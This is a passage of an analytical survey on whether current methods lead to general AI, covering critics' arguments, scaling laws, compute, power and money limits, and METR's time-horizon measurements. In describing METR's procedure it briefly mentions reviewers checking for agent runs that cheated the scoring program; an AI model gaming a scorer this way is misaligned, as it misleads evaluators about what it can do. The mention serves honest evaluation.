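*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) describes a model that writes its own study notes on a passage and then trains on them. Its accuracy on questions about passages it could no longer see rose from 33.5% to 47%, but repeated rounds of training damaged what it had learned earlier. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) reports more success. The model first answers with a worked example in its context, then trains to answer the same way without the example. It learned several skills in turn without getting worse at the earlier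 ones. However, the model was small and the list of skills was short, so the test was far less demanding than months of varied work.

Commercial agents mostly work around the problem by keeping notes. GPT-6 Astra did much better on ARC-AGI-3 when an adapter preserved its hidden reasoning, which suggests memory within a single task is now largely an engineering problem. Notes are less useful for skills that are hard to put into words. A medical student does not become a radiologist by reading a radiologist's notes. There is little public evidence so far of a model getting steadily better at an unfamiliar job over months.

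### Learning from little data

A child has heard perhaps 100 million words by age thirteen. GPT-3's training text was a few thousand times as long. AlphaStar, a Google DeepMind system for the video game StarCraft II, started from 971,000 recorded human games, which at ten minutes each would take more than 18 years of continuous play. Critics infer that methods that need this much data cannot master work for which little data exists.

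One economic reply is that a developer has to train a model only once to run thousands of copies, whereas every human lawyer has to learn the law separately. Inefficient training therefore matters mainly where data are scarce, as they are for robot skills, a company's unwritten practices or a new field of research.

Models also learn much more efficiently from their context than from training. When its reasoning was preserved, Astra usually finished ARC-AGI-3's levels in fewer actions than a typical successful person. It had trained on an enormous amount of material, but adults also bring decades of experience to a new game. Premise (b) now looks false for problems that fit in a model's context. It remains plausible for skills that take long practice, and robots still adjust to their mistakes much more slowly than people do.

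### Errors in long plans

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, argues that a model that produces one token after another cannot reliably carry out long plans. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and the model never recovers. The probability that an answer of n tokens stays correct is then

$$(1-e)^n$$

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported what looked like an example. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With k disks, this takes 2^k − 1 moves. Reasoning models solved small versions but failed almost completely on larger ones, even when the prompt included the algorithm. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus concluded that language models can't be trusted to run algorithms as complexity grows,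 though he added that people shouldn't be used as calculators either. He also accepted that some correct answers were too long for some models to write out.

LeCun's formula can explain why the failure looked so sudden. A model that gets 99.9% of its moves right would solve the puzzle with eight disks 77% of the time, with ten disks 36% of the time and with twelve disks only 2% of the time.

The formula's weak point is the assumption that the model never recovers. If it notices and repairs a mistake with probability r at each step, the share of steps on which it is on course settles at

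$$\frac{r}{r+e}$$

With e at 0.1% and r at 5%, this is 98%, no matter how long the task is. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems has taught models to recheck their steps, and developers can add outside checks. Later in 2025, researchers at the company Cognizant solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes over a million moves, without an error. They asked a language model for one move at a time and took a vote among its answers.

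Tests also show improvement in short-range planning. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University tests models on rearranging stacks of blocks. GPT-4 solved about a third of the problems, and a preview of OpenAI's o1 solved 98% in 2024. The preview solved only 53% when the researchers disguised the same problems with unrelated words, so part of its skill depended on familiar wording.

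### A model of the physical world

LeCun's other main argument is that a system has to foresee the consequences of an action to plan it, and that text leaves out most of what a child learns about this by watching and touching things. Training on video is harder than training on text, because a video can continue in countless ways that differ only in irrelevant detail, such as how each leaf on a tree moves. LeCun therefore wants networks to predict an abstract summary of the next scene instead of its pixels. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) learned in this way from over a million hours of video. After further training on 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan simple grasping movements in laboratories it had never seen. This is good evidence for LeCun's method but not evidence that other methods will fail.

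In January 2022 he said, for example, that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that pushing a table also moves an object on it. About a year later ChatGPT, which had trained on text, could answer such questions correctly.

Guerzhoy classifies this argument as one about learning, since a large enough network could represent a model of the world. Researchers have tested in small experiments whether networks learn such a model. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it a board. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity, its predicted moves changed to match. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on the routes of New York taxis. It gave nearly perfect directions, but its accuracy fell to 67% when they closed 1% of the streets,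 and the map implied by its answers contained impossible roads.

Networks can learn part of a world's structure from sequences alone, but what they learn may be unreliable when conditions change. The leading models of 2026 also train on images, so the limits of text matter less than they did in 2022.

### Tacit knowledge and the body

Hubert Dreyfus, who later described the first-step fallacy, began criticizing AI in the 1960s, when programs stored knowledge as logical statements. He distinguished knowing that something is so from knowing how to do something. *Diagnosing intuition* quotes his view that skills such as riding a bike "cannot be reduced to 'knowing that'". *A Demonstration of the Transition from Ready-to-Hand to Unready-to-Hand* illustrates his criticism with a hammer. A program might store the hammer's weight, shape and color as statements, but skilled users are usually unaware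 of these properties while hammering.

Fjelland (2020) revived this argument against deep learning in *Why General Artificial Intelligence Will Not Be Realized*. He argues that general AI is impossible because an important part of human knowledge is tacit, and nobody can put tacit knowledge into words or a computer program.

When people wrote all the rules by hand, it was sound to argue that knowledge nobody could put into words could not be programmed. But nobody can fully explain how to recognize a face or judge a position in Go, and neural networks have learned to do both from examples. *Is the "Theory-theory" of Understanding a Mistake?* describes machine-learning systems as developing vast repertoires of dispositions shaped by experience, without any explicit theory. Such dispositions are much closer to Dreyfus's "knowing how" than to written rules. The success of these systems supports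 Dreyfus's criticism of the AI of his time but undermines Fjelland's extension of it to later systems.

Fjelland also follows Dreyfus in arguing that computers are not in the world. *Artificial intelligence is an oxymoron* supports a similar view by citing the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who holds that the mind arises from a brain connected to a body and exists partly to serve that body. Damasio may be right about human minds, but systems without bodies already do a great deal of cognitive work. Tacit knowledge remains an obstacle where it leaves no record to learn from, as with a nurse's sense of touch or an office manager's feel for whom to ask first.

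### Arguments from mathematics

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith (2025) repeat the argument of their 2022 first edition that general AI is impossible for mathematical reasons. They hold that human intelligence is a capability of a complex system, the brain and nervous system, and that nobody can model such a system mathematically in a form a computer could run. According to the University at Buffalo, where Smith teaches, they think engineers could not build a machine that rivals even a crow's cognitive performance.

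Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that the argument against general AI shows only that it is impossible in practice with current mathematics, not that it is logically impossible, and does not rule out other kinds of theory. The argument also assumes that a machine can match human intelligence only by modeling the brain, but AlphaZero plays better chess than any person without modeling a chess player's neurons.

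*Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It* claims that no computation can produce understanding, mathematical insight or raw sensation. The best-known argument of this kind comes from the physicist Roger Penrose. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system of rules that includes ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. Penrose says that mathematicians can see that this statement is true, so their minds cannot be running such a system. But they can see this only if they know that the system is consistent, and nobody has established that all of their own reasoning is consistent.

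In 2026, language models proved theorems that specialists had tried to prove for decades. A defender of Penrose can say that the models did so without insight. If so, machines can do research mathematics without insight, and Penrose's argument gives little reason to expect a limit on their performance elsewhere.

### The claimed proof of intractability

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, offer a formal proof that nobody can feasibly build human-like AI by machine learning. They imagine an engineer with perfect data and any learning method, present or future. The data are pairs drawn from a distribution D. Each pair contains a situation s, written as a string of up to n bits, and a behavior that a person might show in it. The engineer must find a program, no longer than a fixed limit, whose algorithm A satisfies

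$$\Pr_{s\sim D_n}[A(s)\in B_s]\;\ge\;\frac{|B_s|}{|B|}+\epsilon(n)$$

B is the set of all possible behaviors and B_s is the set of those that people might show in situation s, so the fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing. If 10 of 1,000 behaviors would be human-like, guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and the program A has to do only slightly better. The margin ε by which A must beat guessing may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. The engineer's method also needs only a modest chance of finding such a program.

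van Rooij and colleagues argue that even this is intractable, meaning that the work grows faster than any fixed power of n. Their proof uses an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives random strings of bits, each labeled 0 or 1, and a guarantee that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that it is intractable to find out which, given standard assumptions in computer science. The proof then runs as follows:

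1. Suppose that some fast method M solves the engineer's problem.

2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance and give its data to M, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviors.

3. Run M many times and test the resulting programs on fresh data.

4. If the best program clearly beats chance, a perfect one must exist. If none does, the labels are almost certainly unpredictable.

M would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Since that problem is intractable, M cannot exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys" that do not even approximate human behavior.

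Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, locates the error in step 2. The engineer needs a method that works on human behavior, but step 2 gives M arbitrary data. A method could learn human behavior and still fail on arbitrary data. The proof therefore shows only that no fast method can learn every distribution, which computer scientists already knew. If human behavior is replaced with ImageNet's labeled photographs, the same proof would imply that AlexNet could not have learned to classify them. It would even imply that learning to tell dark images from light ones is intractable.

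Human behavior is highly structured, and a learning method can exploit that structure just as image networks exploit the structure of photographs. People's chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. One possible objection is that people can carry out any algorithm, including encryption, whose output no learner could predict. Guerzhoy replies that people have small working memories and often need pen and paper, so the data could include their intermediate steps. The algorithms they follow may also already exist as code. He does not claim to have shown that human behavior is learnable.

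*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) proves a simple theorem that helps to explain why worst-case standards are unsuitable here. Let Π(τ, A) be agent A's expected score on task τ. Over all possible mixtures μ of m tasks, its lowest average score is

$$\inf_{\mu}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}[\Pi(\tau,A)]=\min_{j}\,\Pi(\tau_j,A)$$

An agent's lowest average score across all possible mixtures of tasks equals its score on its worst task, because one possible mixture contains only that task. People would also fail a standard that required a high score on every mixture, so a useful claim about general ability has to specify which tasks count and how much weight each gets.

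The performance of current systems also counts against applying the proof to them. Van Rooij and colleagues say that existing systems miss even their low standard, but this is wrong for written text. Language models predict the next word of human writing far better than chance, even after very long passages. No finite experiment could refute a theorem about what happens as n keeps growing, and *10 quick takes about AGI* argues for this reason that complexity theory sets no practical limit on AI.

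Guerzhoy also argues from evolution, a physical process that has already produced creatures with human-level language. If no physical process could do so tractably, either a widely held assumption of computer science is false or something astronomically unlikely happened on Earth. This argument is weaker than his objection to step 2, because evolution took billions of years and did not imitate samples of human behavior.

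### The record of critics' predictions

Some critics have named specific things they said AI could not or would not do. In 2022, for example, Marcus offered Elon Musk a bet on five tasks he thought AI would not master by 2029, including cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen and turning written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check.

| Claimed limit | Made by | Position in December 2026 |
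|---|---|---|
| No model trained only on text can complete "three plus five equals" | Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, 2020 | Overcome the same year by GPT-3 |
| Text cannot teach a model that an object moves with the table under it | LeCun, 2022 | Overcome by about 2023 |
| AI will not convert arbitrary written proofs into checkable form by 2029 | Marcus, 2022 | Partly overcome, with many research-level proofs converted |
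| Language models cannot solve ARC-AGI-2's puzzles or make original discoveries | Various skeptics, 2025 | Overcome in 2026, with the discoveries mainly in mathematics |
| AI will not cook competently in an arbitrary kitchen by 2029 | Marcus, 2022 | Still holds |
| Models do not build up skill on the job as employees do | Various critics | Still holds for work lasting months |
| No machine will rival a crow's cognition | Landgrebe and Smith, 2022 | Still holds for the crow's full range of abilities |

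Most of the limits AI has overcome involved written material or answers a computer could check. The remaining limits involve physical skill or long experience, for which developers have much less data.

A failed prediction should lower confidence in the theory behind it. Suppose someone gives a critic's theory a 50% chance of being true, and thinks that AI will fail a certain test with 90% probability if it is true and 50% if it is false. If AI then passes, the chance that the theory is true falls to

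$$\frac{0.5\times0.1}{0.5\times0.1+0.5\times0.5}\approx17\%$$

The other 83% covers every view on which this theory is wrong, including both the view that current methods lead to general AI and views that expect progress to stop at a different obstacle. For instance, LeCun was wrong about the table, but language models might still never learn from text how wet cloth behaves in a robot's hands.

Predictions that still hold need similar care. As Marcus expected, robots cannot yet cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, but a lack of robot data and a basic flaw in neural networks would explain this equally well. More data would help show which explanation is right, because robots should then improve quickly if data were the problem and only slowly if neural networks had a basic flaw.

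## What has driven the progress and how long it can continue

More data might fix some of the remaining weaknesses of neural networks, but collecting data costs money, and so do the chips used to train on it. Premise (3) is that the causes of recent successes will continue for years. Most of these causes are inputs that companies buy in rapidly growing amounts, so the premise depends largely on how long those amounts can keep growing.

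### The inputs and their growth rates

In 1975 the engineer Gordon Moore predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years. This prediction, known as Moore's law, roughly held for decades. Until about 2010, the compute used to train notable AI systems grew at a similar pace. Researchers then moved from ordinary processors to graphics processors, which do thousands of simple calculations at once, and began to train single models on many of them. Training compute has since grown roughly four- to sixfold a year.

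The first three rates in the table below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) gives the rate for chip sales, and Genewein and colleagues give the rate for algorithms. The rate for training text comes from BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an investor presentation that uses Epoch AI's data. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) estimates how much work the world's AI chips could do running agents. Epoch AI's researchers produced most of these estimates, so an error in their methods could affect several rates at once.

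| Input | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | Since 2023 |
| Cost of a leading training run | 3.5× | Recent years |
| Compute in a leading training run | 5× | Since 2020 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold | 2.5× | Since 2024 |
| Efficiency of training algorithms | 3×, perhaps up to 6× | Past decade |
| Training text for notable language models | 3.6× | 2010–2025 |
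| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6× | Year to late 2026 |

The first three rates are consistent with each other. A training run that costs 3.5 times as much, on chips that do 1.49 times as much computation per dollar, uses about 5.2 times as much compute. On a logarithmic scale, three quarters of that growth comes from bigger budgets and a quarter from better chips.

Recent growth in training compute is uncertain because companies rarely disclose how much they use. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold growth. It lists the training run for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known, at about 5×10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

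Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the gains in algorithms to many small changes that add up. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT reached a different conclusion in 2025. An earlier estimate had put the gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold, but when they tested individual innovations on small models and surveyed the literature for the rest, they could account for less than 100-fold. They traced most of the remaining gain to the switch to the transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models, whose advantage over older designs increases with scale. If they are right, some of the measured progress in algorithms results from growing compute and would slow if that growth slowed.

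### A scaling law for prediction error

Developers paid for ever larger training runs partly because they could predict the results. In 2020 OpenAI researchers showed that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as its size, training data and compute increase. They concluded that most additional compute should go into larger models, so OpenAI made GPT-3 very large relative to the amount of text it was trained on.

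In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of various sizes on various amounts of text, and fitted this formula to the results:

$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

L is the average prediction error, measured as −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is not perfectly predictable. The constants A and B set the size of the other two terms, and the exponents a and b determine how fast those terms shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

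Suppose a developer uses ten times as many parameters and the same data. The size term A/Nᵃ is then multiplied by

$$10^{-0.34}\approx0.46$$

so it falls by about 54%. The total falls much less. For Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their formula, N was 70 billion and D was 1.4 trillion. The formula gives

$$L\approx1.69+0.08+0.16\approx1.94$$

With ten times the parameters, L falls only to about 1.89, because the data term stays at 0.16. With ten times the data as well, it falls to about 1.81. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so the second model needs 100 times as much as Chinchilla did. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a 100-fold increase takes just under three years.

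The formula implied that developers should increase parameters and data at about the same rate, with around 20 tokens per parameter. As predicted, Chinchilla beat Gopher, a DeepMind model four times its size trained with about the same compute on much less text.

The law is now mainly of historical interest as a guide to training models. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed the data from one of the paper's charts and found that the published constants fitted them poorly. Margins of error as narrow as the paper's would have required over 600,000 experiments. The corrected exponents are about 0.35 for model size and 0.37 for data, so extra data helps more than the original paper implied. Developers have also moved away from 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model trained on more data is cheaper to run. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama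 3 on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter.

Prediction error doesn't directly measure ability. In the example above, a hundredfold increase in compute raises the typical probability of the correct next token from about 14% to 16%. The formula doesn't specify which tokens the model predicts better, and they might be the decisive steps of proofs or the names of minor characters in novels. The formula also has no term for the effect of training on human rankings, which led people to prefer one model to another over a hundred times larger. Scores on many tests rise with compute, but researchers have to measure that relationship separately for each test, and Genewein and colleagues note that simple scaling laws sometimes fail.

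### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Developers could at first increase the compute used for reinforcement learning much faster than total training compute, because they started with so little. DeepSeek spent about $294,000 on the training that turned its base model into R1, while the base model's final training run had cost around $6 million. Later in 2025, xAI said Grok 4 had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for learning to predict text. Once reinforcement learning takes up half of a training budget, giving it the whole budget would only double its compute. After that, it can grow no faster than total training compute.

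The most systematic study of returns to this kind of training is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, which Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and colleagues published in October 2025. They used more than 400,000 hours of computing on graphics processors and found that a model's success rate R on problems of the kind it practiced follows an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{R_{\max}-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{half}}/C)^{k}}$$

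C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting success rate and R_max is the ceiling. C_half is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and k sets the steepness of the curve. With k = 1, a developer who uses ten times C_half gets 91% of the possible gain, so the next tenfold increase can add little. Some changes to the training method raised the ceiling, while others only made the model reach it sooner. Larger models had higher ceilings. Developers therefore still need bigger models, as well as a supply of harder problems.

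Reasoning models can also improve by using more compute on each answer. In OpenAI's charts for o1, accuracy on a mathematics contest rose by a similar amount each time this compute was multiplied by the same factor. The philosopher Toby Ord compared the charts in 2025 and estimated that compute for reinforcement learning had to increase 10,000-fold to match the benefit of using 100 times more compute on each answer. But gains from using more compute on each answer also require large increases. On ARC-AGI-1, for example, o3 gained about five percentage points for each tenfold increase.

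According to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), Ord expected the cost of running AI models to become a lasting burden because a company trains a model once but pays for its computation every time someone uses it. Epoch AI disputed his assumptions, noting that this cost has fallen rapidly.

The results so far favor continued investment. Since the first reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning, appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training. The higher rate may not last, because it includes the early period when reinforcement learning was catching up with the rest of training.

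### The falling price of a given result

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to four hundredths of a cent less than 18 months later. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found an average decline of 47% a quarter across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill.

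Chips improve 1.5-fold a year and training algorithms threefold, which together would account for only a 4.5-fold annual fall in prices, less than the actual 13-fold. Other causes probably include more efficient ways of running models and competition between sellers. Competition can cut profit margins only until they reach zero, so part of the 13-fold annual fall is likely to be temporary.

The best models can remain expensive even as the price of matching last year's models falls. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of achieving a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year, while the cost of running the best models on benchmarks rose three- to eighteenfold. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, reports that posted prices, adjusted for model quality, roughly halved each year. But the price buyers paid per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models'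 token use grew faster than the price per token fell.

Zhu and Roodman measured different things. Roodman tracked the cheapest way to reach a fixed score, so the 13-fold saving goes to buyers who are satisfied with last year's performance, while those who always want the best model may save nothing. Falling prices are therefore strong evidence that existing abilities will spread, but much weaker evidence that new ones will arrive on schedule.

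### Why compute cannot keep growing at this rate

Purchased compute grows at a rate equal to

$$g_{\text{compute}}=g_{\text{spending}}\times g_{\text{performance per dollar}}$$

If AI spending grew only as fast as a typical economy, about 3% a year, compute would grow by a factor of 1.03 × 1.49, or about 1.5, each year. A tenfold increase would then take more than five years, compared with 17 months at the recent rate of fivefold a year.

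The leading companies can postpone this by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples, their share after t years is

$$s(t)=0.2\times\left(\tfrac{4}{3}\right)^{t}$$

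This percentage doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% in five. Other large developers want the same chips, so the room for growth could run out sooner. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported that Anthropic's spending on compute was rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

Once the leading companies have most of the chips, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total compute. For that total to keep growing fourfold a year, spending would have to grow about 2.7-fold a year, even after allowing for better chips. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, annual spending would exceed $100 trillion, roughly the size of today's world economy, in less than five years. Epoch AI concludes that such growth would be feasible only if AI greatly sped up economic growth.

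### Power, chips, data and money

In August 2024 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of four limits would allow by 2030. Their central estimates were:

| Limit | Largest possible run, in operations |
|---|---|
| Electric power | 2×10²⁹ |
| Chip production | 9×10²⁹ |
| Training data | 2×10³⁰ |
| Delays in moving data between chips | 3×10³¹ |

Power was the tightest limit, though the estimated ranges for the different limits were wide and overlapped. A training run of 2×10²⁹ operations would be about 400 times as large as Grok 4's. If training compute grew fivefold a year from July 2025, developers would reach that size in early 2029. The study therefore supports premise (3) for two or three more years at the present rate, but not for a decade.

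Newer data on power use suggest a similar date. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the power needs of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every year. The largest in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, used 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households. At that rate of growth, the largest would need almost 10 gigawatts in 2030 and over 300 gigawatts in 2035.

In *AI is going to run out of power* (2026), Horton, a former British energy official, makes the same point about all American AI data centers. Forecasters expect these data centers to grow from 5 gigawatts in 2025 to 50 in 2030. At the same pace, they would need 500 gigawatts by 2035, more electricity than all American customers now buy. According to Epoch AI, companies can build a gigawatt-scale data center in about two years, so they still have time to add a good deal of capacity before 2030.

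Growth in AI chip production has already slowed. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of Nvidia chips.

*Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that users' demand for tokens from AI models has grown faster than supply. By May 2026, the hourly price of renting a graphics processor had risen about 30% since the start of the year. This shortage gives chipmakers a reason to expand.

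The supply of human writing does not grow with demand from AI companies. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that there were about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text. The largest Llama 3 models of that year trained on about 15 trillion. If a developer's training set grew from that size at BOND's rate of 3.6-fold a year, it would include all the usable public text by late 2026. Training sets with disclosed sizes have grown more slowly, and the one for Alibaba's Qwen3 reached 36 trillion tokens in 2025.

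In Hoffmann's formula, if the amount of training data, D, is fixed, adding parameters cannot reduce the data term. Developers can delay this problem by reusing text. In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in experiments that repeating a text up to four times was almost as useful as having new text. Developers also train on images and video, and on solutions that models write and a program checks. Checked solutions are plentiful in mathematics and programming, but there is no comparable supply for nursing or management. A shortage of data is therefore more likely to make AI's abilities uneven than to stop progress.

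Money may limit progress before anything else does. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to $740 billion in capital spending for the year, compared with about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Epoch AI expects worldwide capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June that the combined capital spending of these four companies and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. The Next Web reported in October that Alphabet's and Meta's free cash flow had turned negative.

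Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, studied how Anthropic pays for its computing and concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to expanding it. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, expects total AI capital spending to exceed $10 trillion by the end of the decade. It would reach that total if annual spending started at $1 trillion in 2026 and grew 70% a year through 2029, as fast as the largest cloud companies' spending has grown recently. At that rate, annual spending would be over $8 trillion in 2030, and it is hard to see who would pay for it unless AI had already transformed the economy.

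### Todd's four drivers

In March 2025 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, made one of the most detailed cases that progress would continue until at least 2028. He identified four drivers:

1. Larger base models, which developers train to predict text.
2. Reinforcement learning that teaches those models to reason.
3. More thinking time for each question.
4. Better software for turning models into agents, with memory and tools.

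Todd argued that the drivers reinforce one another. For example, a model that reasons more reliably can usefully reason for longer, and an agent built on it is less likely to make a mistake in a long plan. He also expected a new driver of similar importance to appear every year or two.

Three of the four drivers Todd named have clearly held up. Reinforcement learning has produced much of the improvement since he wrote, including most of the progress on problems whose answers can be checked. Longer thinking has also worked, though it costs more. Todd considered agents the least certain driver, but engineers now use them to rewrite very large programs, and Epoch AI reports that demand for coding and agentic work made use of leading models grow very rapidly in 2026.

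Larger base models are harder to judge. Companies have kept buying chips at about the pace Todd assumed, but they no longer disclose how they divide training compute between text prediction and reinforcement learning. In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large base model that was a modest improvement for its cost, and the company withdrew it from its API within months. Todd had allowed for this and noted that developers would put compute wherever it brought the largest gains.

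Todd did not expect the growth to last. A training run one generation beyond those he foresaw for 2028 would require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, and the one after that trillions. The research workforce would reach a limit too. OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in 2025, and at that rate it would have nearly a million by 2035. He concluded that either AI would be able to transform the economy by around 2030 or progress would slow, and he gave the two outcomes roughly equal odds.

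Suppose each tenfold increase in effective compute has a 10% chance of producing general AI, if it has not already arrived. With training compute growing fivefold a year and algorithms improving threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and the annual chance is about 12%. If both rates fell to 1.5-fold, the chance would be under 4%. If growth had slowed this much by the mid-2030s and general AI had still not arrived, the expected wait from then would be longer than the expected wait from 2026.

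The 10% figure is illustrative, and the calculation assumes that progress depends on effective compute. If general AI needs a new idea, such as a way for models to learn on the job, researchers might find it without larger training runs. A slowdown would also be gradual. Epoch AI points out that even if spending stayed flat, companies would add to their stock of chips for years and could keep training new models.

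Todd thought two developments could prevent the slowdown: AI contributing enough to AI research to make up for the shortage of human researchers, and AI earning enough to pay for the next round of training. Revenue has so far grown faster than he expected. He put Anthropic's 2024 revenue at about $1 billion, and by May 2026 the company was reportedly approaching an annual rate of $45 billion. But its computing bill has grown almost as fast, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

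## Measuring the trend and projecting it forward

Premise (4) holds that progress at the present pace will soon lead to general AI. To test this, researchers need to measure results, not just inputs such as money, chips and data. The measure must also keep working as models improve, which ordinary benchmarks rarely do. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning the top systems all score too high for the test to tell them apart.

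The best-known alternative comes from METR, a research nonprofit that rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its chart of task length against release date is probably the most widely shared evidence that general AI is near. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people who post the chart often imply or say that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

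### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model has an even chance of success. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, on the reasoning that AI agents often struggle more with long sequences of actions than with any single step. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the current procedure:

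1. METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result.

2. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses an expert's estimate.

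3. An agent built on the model attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated the scoring program.

4. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)}=\alpha-\beta\log_2 t$$

Here p(t) is the model's probability of success on a task that takes a person t minutes. A more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how quickly this probability falls as tasks get longer.

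5. METR reads the horizons off the curve. At 50% success the left-hand side is zero, and at 80% it is about 1.39, so

$$t_{50}=2^{\alpha/\beta},\qquad t_{80}=2^{(\alpha-1.39)/\beta}$$

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) recorded METR's first time-horizon estimates for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These imply a β of about 0.56. On the resulting curve, GPT-5 has a 98% chance of completing a one-minute task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

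A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and results on individual tasks vary widely. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

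The human times come from people who had never seen the project before, so what METR calls a two-hour task is two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. An experienced employee might finish it much sooner. A task must also be a single piece of work that can't easily be split up, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

### Horizons from GPT-2 to 2026

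In January 2026, METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The table's middle five rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*. The GPT-2 figure comes from *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), and the Claude Opus 4.6 figure comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
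|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | Not given |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
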